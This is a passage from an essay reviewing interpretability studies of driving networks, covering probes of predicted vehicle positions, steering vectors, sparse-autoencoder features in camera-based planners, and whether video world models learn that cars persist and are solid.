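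Jost and colleagues found that information about a few road users improved a network's forecasts, but information about a larger number made them worse. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so the forecasts were only slightly better than if the network had ignored all other road users. When the team separately trained networks with the same design, the road users that helped also differed from one network to another. This suggests that the networks had not all learned how vehicles affect one another.

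Some of the harm probably comes from judging with hindsight. A taxi's brake lights are a good reason to expect the car behind it to slow down, but if that car changes lane instead, the taxi counts as harmful. Some road users would count as harmful by this measure even with a perfect forecaster. Hindsight doesn't explain why the total benefit was so small, though. Perhaps, as with planning on nuScenes, information about other road users adds little to what can be predicted from a vehicle's own recent motion.

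### The last second before a collision

Jeon and colleagues examined what the probe read from the network's activity before the ego vehicle collided. For each grid cell they computed (w − a)/a, where w is the probability that the probe gave to the cell in a ten-step window before the collision and a is the cell's average probability over whole runs. A value of 0.5 means that the probe gave a vehicle in that cell a probability 50 per cent higher than average.

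If the network had anticipated the danger, the values near the ego vehicle should have risen three or four seconds before impact. In the imitation network, they stayed weak and scattered until the last second (ten steps), when they concentrated close to the ego vehicle. The reinforcement-learning network showed the same pattern, but it crashed so rarely that the team had too few cases for many of the cells.

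Whether one second is enough time to brake depends on the closing speed. With one second left, the gap d equals the closing speed v multiplied by one second, so the braking formula a = v²/2d gives a required deceleration of v/2. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, that is a gentle 2.5 m/s². At 20 m/s it is 10 m/s², about as much as tyres can deliver on a dry road. Jeon and colleagues' conclusion that the signal comes too late for effective avoidance is therefore right for fast encounters, but not necessarily for slow ones.

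Even the late signal may not be a prediction. One second before impact, the other vehicle is often within a cell or two of the ego vehicle, so activity that represents its current position could produce much the same reading. The analysis also covers only runs that ended in a crash, so we don't know whether the signal came earlier in runs where the network avoided one. An earlier signal in those runs would make late prediction a plausible cause of the crashes. If the signal came just as late, the network must have avoided crashing in some other way.

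### What happens when someone changes the prediction

Changing the Othello network's internal representation of the board changed its moves, and researchers can use the same kind of test to see whether a driving network plans by its predictions. Jeon and colleagues adapted their method from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets.

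Bush and colleagues trained probes to read which way the network would later move, or push a box, at each square of the board. A probe has a list of weights for each answer, and this list is also a direction in the network's activity. They could make the network represent a different plan by adding the direction to its activity at a square. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, and tried to make the network take the long one. When they intervened in its last layer, it took the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases, compared with 27.8 per cent when they added random directions of similar size. For the route of a box, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent. The interventions therefore changed the network's behaviour as well as its activity.

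In the driving networks, each surrounding vehicle has its own list of 128 numbers in an early layer. Call this list g_o for vehicle o. The intervention is:

g′_o = g_o + (α/|S|) Σ_s w_l^s

Here l is the grid cell where the team wants the network to predict the vehicle will be, and w_l^s is the probe's direction for that cell at future time s. S is the set of future times, |S| is the number of times in it, and α sets the strength of the change. The formula averages the cell's directions over the times in S and adds the result, scaled by α, to the activity for that one vehicle, leaving the activity for all other vehicles unchanged. The rest of the network then runs as usual, and a second probe reads the ego vehicle's planned positions from a later layer.

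In some scenes, the team used this to move another vehicle's predicted position onto the ego vehicle's path, to see whether the plan would change to avoid it. In others, they replaced a wrong prediction with the right one, to see whether the plan improved. They labelled 100 scenes by hand for each network and dropped the unsuitable ones. In the first test, the decoded plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation network, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning network and 40 of 64 for SMART. Correcting a wrong prediction succeeded in 8 of 16, 5 of 5 and 7 of 13 cases respectively.

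This is evidence that the network uses its predictions to make decisions. The imitation network changed its route in 20 of the 23 cases where it needed to, but sped up in only 4 of the 15 where the altered prediction gave it reason to. Cercola and colleagues had found a similar split in Alpamayo, where the cameras influenced sideways motion much more than speed. The two systems differ so much that the similarity could be a coincidence, but a network that had learned to keep its current speed would behave this way.

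The results are less conclusive than those from Sokoban. Jeon and colleagues decoded the changed plan from the network's activity but did not have the vehicle drive it. Two of the networks output only the next action, so the plan decoded by the probe may only indicate where the vehicle is likely to end up. The paper includes individual examples in which a random label left the plan unchanged or spoiled it, but gives no overall success rate for random changes. Without that rate, it is hard to tell how many of the changed plans were a response to the new prediction and how many came from disturbing the network in any way.

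The intervention also may not have changed a *prediction*. A vehicle that will be in a certain cell in one second is usually in or near that cell now, so the direction for its future position probably overlaps with the one for its present position. If so, a network that only steers around whatever is in its way now would also pass the test. One could check this by changing the activity so that a probe's reading of the vehicle's future position changes but a probe's reading of its present position does not. If the plan still changed, the network would be using a prediction to plan.

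### Steering a forecast

In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) changed the forecasts of three networks, Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR, which predict a road user's path from its recent movement and surroundings. Linear probes could detect from the networks' activity how fast the road user was moving, whether it was accelerating, which way it was turning and whether it was a vehicle or a pedestrian. For RedMotion trained on Waymo's data, the speed probe was 94.5 per cent accurate. Past speed is part of the input, so this is not surprising in itself.

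They then built "control vectors". For speed, they collected the network's activity for fast and slow road users, subtracted one from the other in pairs, and found the main direction v of the differences. Adding τv to the activity, where τ is a number they choose, should make the network treat a road user as faster or slower than it is.

For changes of up to 50 per cent in either direction, the forecast speed changed almost in proportion to τ, with a correlation of 0.988. Refining the vector with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activity into many separate features, raised this to 0.993. In one example, Taş and Wagner used the vector to raise the speed of a vehicle approaching a right turn, and the forecast moved to a different route that still followed the lanes. The network had therefore connected the vehicle's speed with where it could plausibly go. Steering the network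 didn't always produce a sensible forecast. When a vehicle was turning left, a strong push to the right produced a forecast in which it stood still.

They also tested whether the vectors could help with unfamiliar driving. They altered Waymo's recordings so that every road user moved at about half its real speed in the part to be forecast. RedMotion's best forecast was then off by 3.27 metres on average. Setting the speed vector to −50 reduced the error to 1.17 metres without further training. But the researchers knew that traffic had slowed down and chose the setting themselves. The test shows that the network's forecasts can be adjusted for slower traffic, but not that the network can apply what it has learned to a new case by itself.

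Taş and Wagner also built a vector that runs from pedestrian to vehicle, and it was only 10.9 degrees from their vector for speed. In a space of 128 dimensions, two directions chosen at random are usually close to perpendicular. Taş and Wagner expected the two vectors to be similar, since vehicles generally move faster than people on foot. But the similarity matters for whether such networks represent vehicles as a kind of thing, because pushing the network's activity towards "vehicle" is almost the same as pushing it towards "fast". The networks may still distinguish a car from a pedestrian in some way that this vector misses, because a single direction captures only the largest difference between the two groups. Comparing pedestrians with cars moving at walking pace would show whether any difference remains once speed is the same.

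## Are there features inside the network that stand for a car, and do they govern its decisions?

The networks that Jeon and colleagues probed received a list of the surrounding vehicles. A network that works from camera images must either find the vehicles in the pixels or drive without finding them. If it finds them, some part of its internal activity should respond to cars, and changing that part should change how it drives.

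### PilotNet's saliency maps

An early search of this kind used PilotNet, a steering network that Bojarski's team at NVIDIA had trained in 2016 without labels for cars. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affected the steering.

Each of PilotNet's five convolutional layers produces a set of grids that record how strongly various patterns appear at each place in the image. The team averaged the grids within each layer. They then enlarged the top layer's average to the size of the one below, multiplied the two, and repeated this down to the input image. The resulting map keeps the places that are active in every layer, since activities of 0.9 and 0.8 multiply to 0.72 but 0.9 and 0.1 to only 0.09.

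In one picture, the map highlighted the lane lines and the lower edges of cars but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. On a street without painted lanes, it highlighted the parked cars, and on another road it highlighted the grass at the edge. It also highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle, although as far as the team knew, the training data contained no such vehicle, particularly in that pose.

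High activity doesn't prove influence, so the team also moved parts of the image. They first shifted only the highlighted regions sideways, with a 30-pixel margin, and then only the background. Across 200 images, shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole image, and shifting the background changed it much less.

This is good evidence that the highlighted regions controlled the steering. But the team moved cars, lane lines and road edges together, so the test doesn't show how much of the effect came from cars. A saliency map also shows where the influential pixels are, but not what the network represents there. A row of parked cars and a strip of grass both mark the side of the road, so a network with a single pattern for the edge of the drivable area, and none for cars, could have produced the same maps, including the one with the construction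 vehicle.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Inspecting single units rarely shows what a network represents, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A network can also represent more things than it has units, by using a direction in its activity, spread over many units, for each one. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the activity down into these directions, which are called features.

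Let x be the list of numbers that one layer of the driving network computes. The autoencoder turns x into a longer list z, which gives the strength of each feature. It also learns a dictionary D that contains one direction for each feature. Dz is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its strength, and it should come out close to x. Training reduces

L = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds a penalty of λ for every unit of strength, which pushes most strengths to zero, so the autoencoder reconstructs each case from only a few features. Another version, called top-k, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths.

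Suppose a layer has only two numbers. The first is high when a vehicle is ahead, and the second is high when something is close. For a close vehicle ahead, the layer computes x = (3, 4). An autoencoder with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reconstruct this exactly with strengths of 3 and 4. With a penalty of λ = 0.1 per unit of strength, its loss is 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7. If it used only the first feature, the reconstruction would be (3, 0) and the squared error alone would be 16.

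Adding a third feature, (0.6, 0.8), for "close vehicle ahead" lowers the loss to 0.5, because at a strength of 5 this feature gives (3, 4) by itself. If close vehicles ahead are common in the data, training will favour this combined feature, even though the driving network represents "vehicle ahead" and "close" separately. So when an autoencoder finds a feature for a particular kind of car, that feature may come from the way the autoencoder was trained and not from the driving network.

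### Two planners that learned from annotated cars

*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two camera-based planners, GTRS and iPad. GTRS, from *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), scores thousands of candidate paths and picks the best. It has a separate output, or head, for each aspect of a path, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and making progress. iPad, from the paper of the same name (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), improves a smaller set of paths over several rounds, using the parts of the images around each path, and then gives each path one overall score.

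Neither planner learned about cars from human driving alone. The image-processing part of GTRS started as a network already trained either to detect objects in three dimensions or to estimate depth, depending on the version. Motzkus and Bernhard mention its convolutional layers, which suggests they used a version that started from an object detector.

GTRS also builds on an earlier planner, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Hydra-MDP*. Copying human paths had not been enough to prevent collisions, so they simulated every candidate path in every training scene among the annotated positions of the other road users and recorded whether it hit anything. They then trained the planner to predict these results from its sensor data. The planner chose a path by combining its scores, with much less weight on the imitation score than on most of the others.

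iPad learned from simulated scores too. For each path, it also had to predict the corner positions of the first object that the path would hit and of the first that it would come dangerously close to.

This kind of training strongly rewards a network for representing vehicles. Motzkus and Bernhard's findings can therefore show how such a representation is organised and whether the planner uses it, but not whether a network could form one from training on steering alone.

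### Several features for one car ahead

Motzkus and Bernhard attached their autoencoders just before the scoring stage, where the network has a separate list of numbers for each candidate path. A feature there can reflect both the scene and the path being scored. For GTRS they preferred a top-k autoencoder with 256 features, which kept the strongest 64 for each path. With so many active at once, each feature probably accounts for only a small part of the activity.

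An autoencoder's features come without labels, so people have to work out what each one means. Motzkus and Bernhard collected the scenes in which a feature was strongest and looked for what the scenes had in common. They also grouped features that tended to be active together. One group responded to junctions and lane markings, another to straight roads, and a third to following other road users. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour.

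They also traced each feature's contribution back to the image, which gives a saliency map for a single feature. In one scene, the input image showed two moments side by side, and two features each highlighted the car ahead at one of the moments. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that the network distinguishes the car at one time from the car at another. But the two moments occupied different halves of the image, so the features may have differed only in which half they covered. If so, the network would have handled one car as two patterns in two places, which is evidence against sameness across appearances, at least at this level of detail.

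A third feature in that scene responded to a car ahead on roads with a similar layout. A fourth responded to yellow markings at left turns. It was highly active but lowered the score of the chosen path, which went straight. A feature can therefore be active because something is present and still lower a path's score.

The names are uncertain. The scenes that activate a feature most strongly show only its extremes, and the same feature may respond weakly to many other things. Motzkus and Bernhard warn that the maps can mislead, since a feature might respond to lighting or weather, which has no particular location. In GTRS, the design of the image network also tends to produce high values in the middle of the map for any feature. A car ahead usually appears there too, so a bright spot over the car is weaker evidence than it seems that the feature stands for a car.

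When researchers removed iPad's rear camera, none of the features changed. Whatever iPad represented about cars apparently didn't come from that camera, so it would not have represented a car approaching from directly behind unless another camera captured it. Training did little to reward detecting such cars, because the collision score counted only collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault.

### From features to scores

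To measure whether the features affected the choice of path, Motzkus and Bernhard changed them one at a time. Let f_h(z) be the score from head h when the features have the strengths z. They replaced the strength of one feature, zᵢ, with its average z̄ᵢ over the whole dataset and computed

I(h, i) = average of |f_h(z) − f_h(z with zᵢ = z̄ᵢ)|.

If a head scores a path 0.6 when a car-ahead feature is strong and 0.9 when the feature is set to its average, the feature's influence is 0.3. This intervention tests whether the network uses the feature in its decisions, but the absolute value doesn't show whether the feature raised or lowered the score. Motzkus and Bernhard measured each feature's influence in the ten scenes where that feature was strongest, so the effect in ordinary traffic is probably smaller.

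Between them, the car-ahead features influenced every head. Some of these links are easy to explain. A vehicle ahead limits how far the ego vehicle can get, and if the vehicle ahead is driving normally, the space behind it is probably drivable. But different features influenced different sets of heads. Motzkus and Bernhard think the network contains several partly redundant versions of "following a car", which its heads use in different ways.

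They then repeated the analysis for forward paths that would probably run into the car ahead. The car-ahead features had a much stronger influence on the two heads that score collisions and time to collision. This is the study's best evidence that the features function partly as a concept of a car, because their effect depended on how the car and the path were related, as it should if the network represents the car as something it could hit. A simple detector for cars ahead would respond the same way whichever path the planner was considering. However, a sofa in the same place ought to have the same effect, and they don't report whether it would.

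The influence on traffic-light compliance is harder to interpret. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute it to coincidence in the data, because a close vehicle ahead often means a queue at a junction. They regard it as a flaw, since the score ought to depend on the light itself. But a person who sees a line of stopped cars also suspects a red light, and is often right. The network's link between stopped cars and a red light could be part of a connected understanding of traffic, or it could be a shortcut. One way to tell would be to test a scene where the light is plainly green and the car ahead has broken down. If the network had properly connected the facts, its score would depend on the visible light and not on the stopped car.

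### Suppressing three features

In a final test, Motzkus and Bernhard set three features to zero in every scene and measured how well GTRS drove. They had chosen the first because it had a negative influence on several heads, and the other two because they were closely related to it. A simulation based on real recordings ran the planned paths for a few seconds. The scores in the table range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

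| Score | Autoencoder in place | Three features set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Overall (EPDMS) | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The overall score rose by 0.096 without retraining the planner, and it ended above the 0.524 that GTRS reached with no autoencoder. The vehicle drove more cautiously and covered less distance, but it left the road less often and had fewer collisions.

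The scoring rule favours such a trade. Its original form, which Guo and colleagues used for iPad, is

score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12,

where NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. If progress drops by 0.1, a path that is otherwise perfect loses 0.5/12, or about 0.04. A crash or an excursion onto the pavement multiplies the whole score and can wipe it out.

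So people can change how the network drives by changing features inside it. But Motzkus and Bernhard did not identify these three as features for cars, so the table doesn't show that a representation of cars governs the driving. It is also unclear whether the three features were faulty, because the autoencoder itself affects the planner. With nothing suppressed, the overall score ranged from 0.418 to 0.552 across the top-k versions that Motzkus and Bernhard tried, and the best version also beat the planner without an autoencoder. Setting three other randomly chosen features to zero would show how much of the gain comes from picking the right ones.

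Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, trained sparse autoencoders on a simple planner with a single camera, then trained a small add-on that used the autoencoders' features to help choose a path. The add-on reduced the error in choosing paths by 3.44 per cent and did better than the same add-on without the features, so the features contained information useful for driving. But the add-on had learned to use them, so the result doesn't show whether the original planner used them too.

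### One concept, many cases or a product of the method?

A critic could cite the many car-ahead features as evidence that the network has no general concept of a car. If it has one pattern for a close white van and another for a distant dark hatchback, it may have stored only a family of separate cases, which would make it fractured in Kumar and colleagues' sense. Colour is the most suspicious of the differences, because it rarely affects how anyone should drive.

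Research on autoencoders gives reason to doubt this reading, although nearly all of it concerns language models or artificial data. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) found that autoencoders tend to split a single yes-or-no property into several features, even when they could have used those features for other properties. In an artificial example with only two underlying groups, an autoencoder with many features reached a lower loss than an ideal one with exactly two, so the splits were not just accidents of one training run. An autoencoder can therefore produce several car features from a network that has a single representation of "car ahead".

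The features researchers find also depend on the size of the autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) showed that a feature in a large autoencoder is often a combination of features in a smaller one, much as "close vehicle ahead" combined two simpler features in the example above. Small autoencoders also miss features that larger ones find. The number of features for cars therefore depends on how many features the researchers allowed, so it can't be used to determine how many concepts a network has.

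The features an autoencoder finds also depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, with about 131,000 features from a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features appeared in both. Top-k autoencoders, the type that Motzkus and Bernhard preferred, were less consistent than the older type, which penalises feature strength. If someone repeated the GTRS study with new starting weights, some of the car-ahead features might well be different.

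Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that features which fail to reappear can still reflect a structure that does. For example, a network might represent the car ahead by two numbers, distance and size, which together form a plane within the network's activity. One autoencoder might describe the plane with a feature for "close and small" and another for "far and large", while a second autoencoder divides it along different lines. The features differ but the plane is the same, so the plane is a better candidate for the network's representation of a car than any one feature in it. They also found that the features which do reappear carry most of the information that matters for the network's output, so a search for the concept of a car should begin with those.

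Motzkus and Bernhard warn that an autoencoder with too many features may also mislead by learning to recognise individual drives. The recordings behind GTRS and iPad contain several moments from each drive and show some places more than once. When they compared versions of the autoencoder, Motzkus and Bernhard therefore gave lower scores to those whose features made it easy to tell which recording a scene came from. They suspect that one type, which builds its features from typical examples in the data, did badly for this reason. If an autoencoder had memorised a drive, one would expect to see a feature for "car ahead on a road like this one". One could check by counting how many different drives appear among the scenes that activate the feature most strongly.

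A more useful test is what the features lead to. Someone can notice that one car is white and another is close and still have one concept of a car, because both cars have the same kinds of consequences: either can brake, and either would be hard to hit without damage. The results from GTRS are mixed on this test. All the car-ahead features feed into the scoring, and as a group they matter more when a path would hit the car. But they differ in which scores they affect, and nobody has shown that these differences match real differences between the cars. If repainting the car ahead in the image changed the collision score, that would be strong evidence that the network has a family of cases rather than one concept.

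### Concepts supplied by people

Researchers can also avoid having to name features by choosing the concepts first and making the planner use them. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, did this in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, which *Nature* published in September 2026. Their Concept-Wrapper Network fits into the middle of an existing planner and translates its internal activity into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner then has to choose a path based on those concepts. The planner in the study received a list of detected objects, not images.

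According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the team trained the module on 130 million example scenes, each labelled with several concepts. They also trained it to make the same driving decisions as the original planner. Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer and co-author of the study, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the team found a difference of less than 1 per cent in driving performance between the system and leading planners.

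The team installed the system in a test vehicle with a safety driver. The vehicle kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the cause, but the vehicle still stopped after the team removed the cone. The display showed that the planner was registering a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was none. Tomov traces this to the planner's past training data.

This is a clear case of a representation governing a decision, because the vehicle stopped when the planner's activity represented a car that wasn't there. It also suggests that the representation was only loosely tied to cars, since something else about the scene could activate it without a stopped vehicle. In Boge's terms, it looks like a stand-in for the concept. People also sometimes mistake a shadow for a car, but they seldom do so repeatedly at the same spot.

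In another test the vehicle reliably stopped for a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed that the planner was taking the cyclist into account. The concepts on the display indicated that it was not, even though the vehicle's sensors had detected the cyclist. The planner chose a path that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency braking system stopped the vehicle each time. The team used an early, experimental planner with known gaps, so neither case shows how common such failures are in current systems.

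The method gives only limited evidence about what driving networks learn for themselves, because people chose the concepts and the module learned them from labelled examples. If the module outputs "approaching stopped vehicle", that shows that the planner's activity contained enough information to predict the label, but the original planner may not have grouped stopped vehicles together as one kind of thing. Strictly speaking, the explanations also apply to the planner with the module inside it, and they hold for the original only where the two make the same decisions for the same reasons.

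The Concept-Wrapper Network is also limited to the concepts on its list, whereas an autoencoder can find features nobody expected, such as separate ones for cars of different colours. For a car driving behind the pickup towed backwards, the network might report that a vehicle was close. If the planner had also detected that the pickup was facing one way and moving the other, the network could not report this unless the list had an entry for it.

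## Do models that predict driving video learn that cars are lasting, solid objects?

GTRS, iPad and Motional's planner all learned about cars with the help of human labels. A model can learn to predict video without such labels. If it then treats a car as a single solid object that still exists when a bus hides it, it must have learned this from the footage. That would be strong evidence that driving data can teach a network what a car is.

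### What predicting the next frames rewards

Engineers train a video world model by giving it the first few frames of a recorded clip and having it predict the rest. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, write the loss for a clip of L frames, of which the model receives the first c, as

−log p(I_{c+1}, …, I_L | I_1, …, I_c),

where I_1 is the first frame. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the frames that the camera recorded. Some models break images into tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary, and predict them one after another, much as a language model predicts words. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step until a video remains.

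Training a model to predict driving video rewards it for predicting that cars persist while they are out of sight. Suppose a hatchback 4 metres long drives at 10 m/s behind a parked bus 12 metres long. Seen from the side, the car is fully hidden for about 0.8 seconds, or 8 frames at ten frames per second. A model that shows it reappearing at the correct end of the bus, at the correct moment and in the correct colour will have a lower loss than one that doesn't.

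When a car is hidden behind a bus, the video looks the same as it would if the road behind the bus were empty, so a model that has lost track of the car makes no mistake until the car reappears. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* uses a game of Connect Four on a board 1,000 discs high to illustrate the problem. A program with no information about the board can pick columns at random and still make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because the columns are hardly ever full.

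Losing track of a distant car also adds little to the error that the model is trained to reduce. If the camera's view is 60 degrees wide, a car 40 metres ahead fills about 0.2 per cent of the picture, and the error is averaged over all the pixels. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives this small effect as a reason not to rely on pixels alone. Its model also has to output the states of up to three surrounding vehicles, which makes it represent other vehicles, but people are again supplying the category.

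### Which driving models receive boxes

*GAIA-1* (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023) presents a token-predicting model from the British company Wayve. The model takes video, text and the ego vehicle's actions as input, but no boxes around other cars. The paper lists scene dynamics and an understanding of geometry among the properties that emerged in training, but a model can generate convincing streets and still fail to bring back a car that passes behind a bus. Its successor, *GAIA-2* (2025), generates several camera views at once. This further encourages the model to represent objects as lasting, because a car that leaves one camera's view and enters the next has to remain the same car.

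Other developers give their models more information. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes several models. DrivingWorld generates video from earlier images and the ego vehicle's own position and heading, and Vista also lets the user control the ego vehicle's actions. DriveDreamer starts from one frame plus structured information about the traffic. OccWorld works with data on which parts of three-dimensional space are occupied instead of pictures. Waymo's structured scene descriptions already list other road users, and the company has a model that can replay a recorded drive along a different route.

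Some models built to generate crash videos, such as Ctrl-Crash, receive a box marking each vehicle's position throughout the clip. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* that these models only fill in the appearance of events that the boxes already determine. If the boxes specify where a hatchback is while it passes behind a bus, its correct reappearance is not evidence that the model has learned that hidden cars still exist.

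Labels can even make it harder for a network to learn that hidden cars still exist. In nuScenes, the labels for a vehicle usually stop when the sensors lose it, so training on them doesn't reward a network for keeping track of a hidden car. *BeyondSight* (2026) fills these gaps by reconstructing where the hidden vehicles must have been, which raises the number of labelled boxes from 932,000 to 1.33 million. The method works only for vehicles that keep moving roughly as before, not for one that turns while hidden.

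The company comma.ai has used a video model as a simulator to train another network to drive. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes the simulator, which is based on recorded human driving and produces both images and the correct actions. The network learned basic driving without any engineered behaviours. But it controlled only the steering, which depends much less on other cars than braking does, so its success is weak evidence that the simulated cars behaved like real ones.

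### Matching the nearest case

Sceptics can draw their best evidence from Kang and colleagues, who replaced traffic with moving balls so that they could measure every error. In the simplest test, a ball crosses the screen at constant speed. The model receives three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generates the rest of a 32-frame video. A program then finds the ball in each frame and computes

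e = (1 / N|T|) Σ_i Σ_t |v_i,t − v̂_i,t|,

the average difference between the ball's speed in the generated video, v, and its speed in the simulator, v̂, over N balls and |T| frames.

A model with 310 million weights, trained on 3 million videos, had an error of 0.012 for speeds and sizes within the range of its training data and 0.427 for those outside it. Even perfect videos had an error of 0.010, because the measuring program is slightly inaccurate. More data didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range. A smaller model's error there was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

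The models' mistakes resembled their training videos. When a model had trained only on slow and fast balls, a ball that started at a medium speed tended to become slow or fast. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction mid-screen. Kang and colleagues suspect that it was imitating the closest training video, in which the ball moved the other way.

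In another test, the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares. When the team gave the model three frames of a red square, the square turned into a ball. In all 1,400 tests of this kind, the object kept its colour and changed its shape. The team paired other properties in the same way and found that the models matched by colour first, then size, then speed, then shape.

The model failed to treat objects as permanent in the shape test, even though nothing was hidden. Every object in the training videos kept its shape throughout, so the rules "things keep their shape" and "red things are round" fitted the data equally well, and the model followed the second. Marcus's small networks had similarly learned to end every number in 0 instead of copying the last digit.

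The towed pickup also combines familiar properties in an unfamiliar way, because it faces the camera while moving away, and vehicles that face the camera usually approach it. If a driving model matches cases in the same way, it might continue a few frames of the pickup moving away with frames in which the pickup comes closer or its headlights turn into tail lights.

But Kang and colleagues also found that more varied training videos helped a great deal. In a harder test, a red ball moved among four other objects chosen from eight kinds, giving 70 possible combinations. People judged 67 per cent of a model's videos of unfamiliar combinations to be physically abnormal after training on 6 combinations, but only 10 per cent after training on 60. The models also handled medium speeds correctly once the gap between the slow and fast training videos was small enough.

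Red cars come in many shapes, so inferring shape from colour would do little to improve a driving model's predictions. The direction a car faces is much more consistently linked to the way it moves, so I expect models to have more trouble separating those two.

### Predicting a description instead of pixels

A model that predicts pixels has to account for every leaf and reflection, most of which nobody could predict. V-JEPA, a model from Meta, avoids this by predicting its own learned description of the video. One network, the encoder, turns video into lists of numbers. During training, another network predicts these numbers for masked parts of the video. The encoder can then leave out details that are too unpredictable to be useful.

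Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA with a method from research on infants. They showed it pairs of videos that differed in one event. In one video of a pair, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out. At each moment t they measured

s_t = ‖ẑ_t − z_t‖,

the distance between the numbers the model predicted, ẑ_t, and the numbers its encoder produced from the actual video, z_t. If the score is higher for the impossible video, the model has told the two apart. Guessing would be right half the time.

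V-JEPA was right on 98 per cent of the pairs in one collection, 66 per cent in another and 62 per cent in a third. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than networks with random weights. The table gives results for a smaller version of V-JEPA on particular properties.

| Property | Test collection | V-JEPA, % correct | Untrained networks, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | IntPhys | 85.7 | 51.4 |
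| Object permanence | GRASP | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| Object permanence | InfLevel | 72.1 | 52.5 |
| Keeping the same shape | IntPhys | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| Falling without support | GRASP | 98.1 | 58.4 |

This is good evidence that a network can learn object permanence from video alone. V-JEPA had trained on ordinary videos, without object labels or examples from the tests. A version trained on only 128 hours of video still did better than chance. The gain in shape constancy contrasts with Kang's result with the red square, although the two studies used very different training videos.

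The results for solidity were much worse. V-JEPA did not do significantly better than an untrained network on either collection that tested solidity, or on collisions. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the model received too few frames per second to follow exact contact between objects. A model with these results might keep track of a hatchback behind a bus without having learned that the hatchback can't drive through the bus.

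### Permanence and solidity in newer models

Video models have improved a great deal since 2024, but they still fail to keep track of objects. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on animated scenes in which objects pass behind screens, travel inside containers or run into barriers. Each model received the first half of a scene and had to generate the second. In one test, three balls rolled into a tunnel, and Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 produced four on the other side. Seedance 2.5 correctly rotated a turntable carrying three cups but then lifted the wrong one to reveal the ball. Gemini Omni Flash edits the existing clip frame by frame instead of continuing it, which may explain some of its errors.

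The team also trained an existing 16-billion-weight model on 1.5 million such scenes. Human judges ranked it third overall and first among the four models that continue a clip from its last frame. Its lead over the next of those four implies that it would win about 78 per cent of direct comparisons between them. It ranked first and third on the two permanence tasks, but second, fifth and eighth on the three solidity tasks. So the training seems to have helped more with permanence than with solidity, as V-JEPA's training had.

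This does not yet show that the model could apply permanence to new types of scene, because the exam used the same 150 types as the training data, with new details. The models also differed in design, so the training may not explain the whole lead. *MemoBench* (2026) tested ten models on 360 videos, some of them real, in which something disappears and comes back, and found that none reliably kept track of objects while they were out of sight.

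*VehDyn* (2026) simulated 10,080 driving situations and checked whether 12 video models moved the ego vehicle as its weight, tyres and speed required. The best models followed the right path almost perfectly, but none reached 92 per cent of the reference score for motion consistent with the forces on the vehicle. Better-looking videos did not reliably have more accurate physics. The roads contained no other traffic, so the test did not check whether other cars last or collide.

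Chen and colleagues tested crashes, using 25,000 simulated and 12,000 real collisions. From each generated video, they estimated the vehicles' positions and speeds and checked whether the crash conserved momentum:

J = ‖p⁺ − p⁻‖ / Σ m_i ‖v_i⁻‖,

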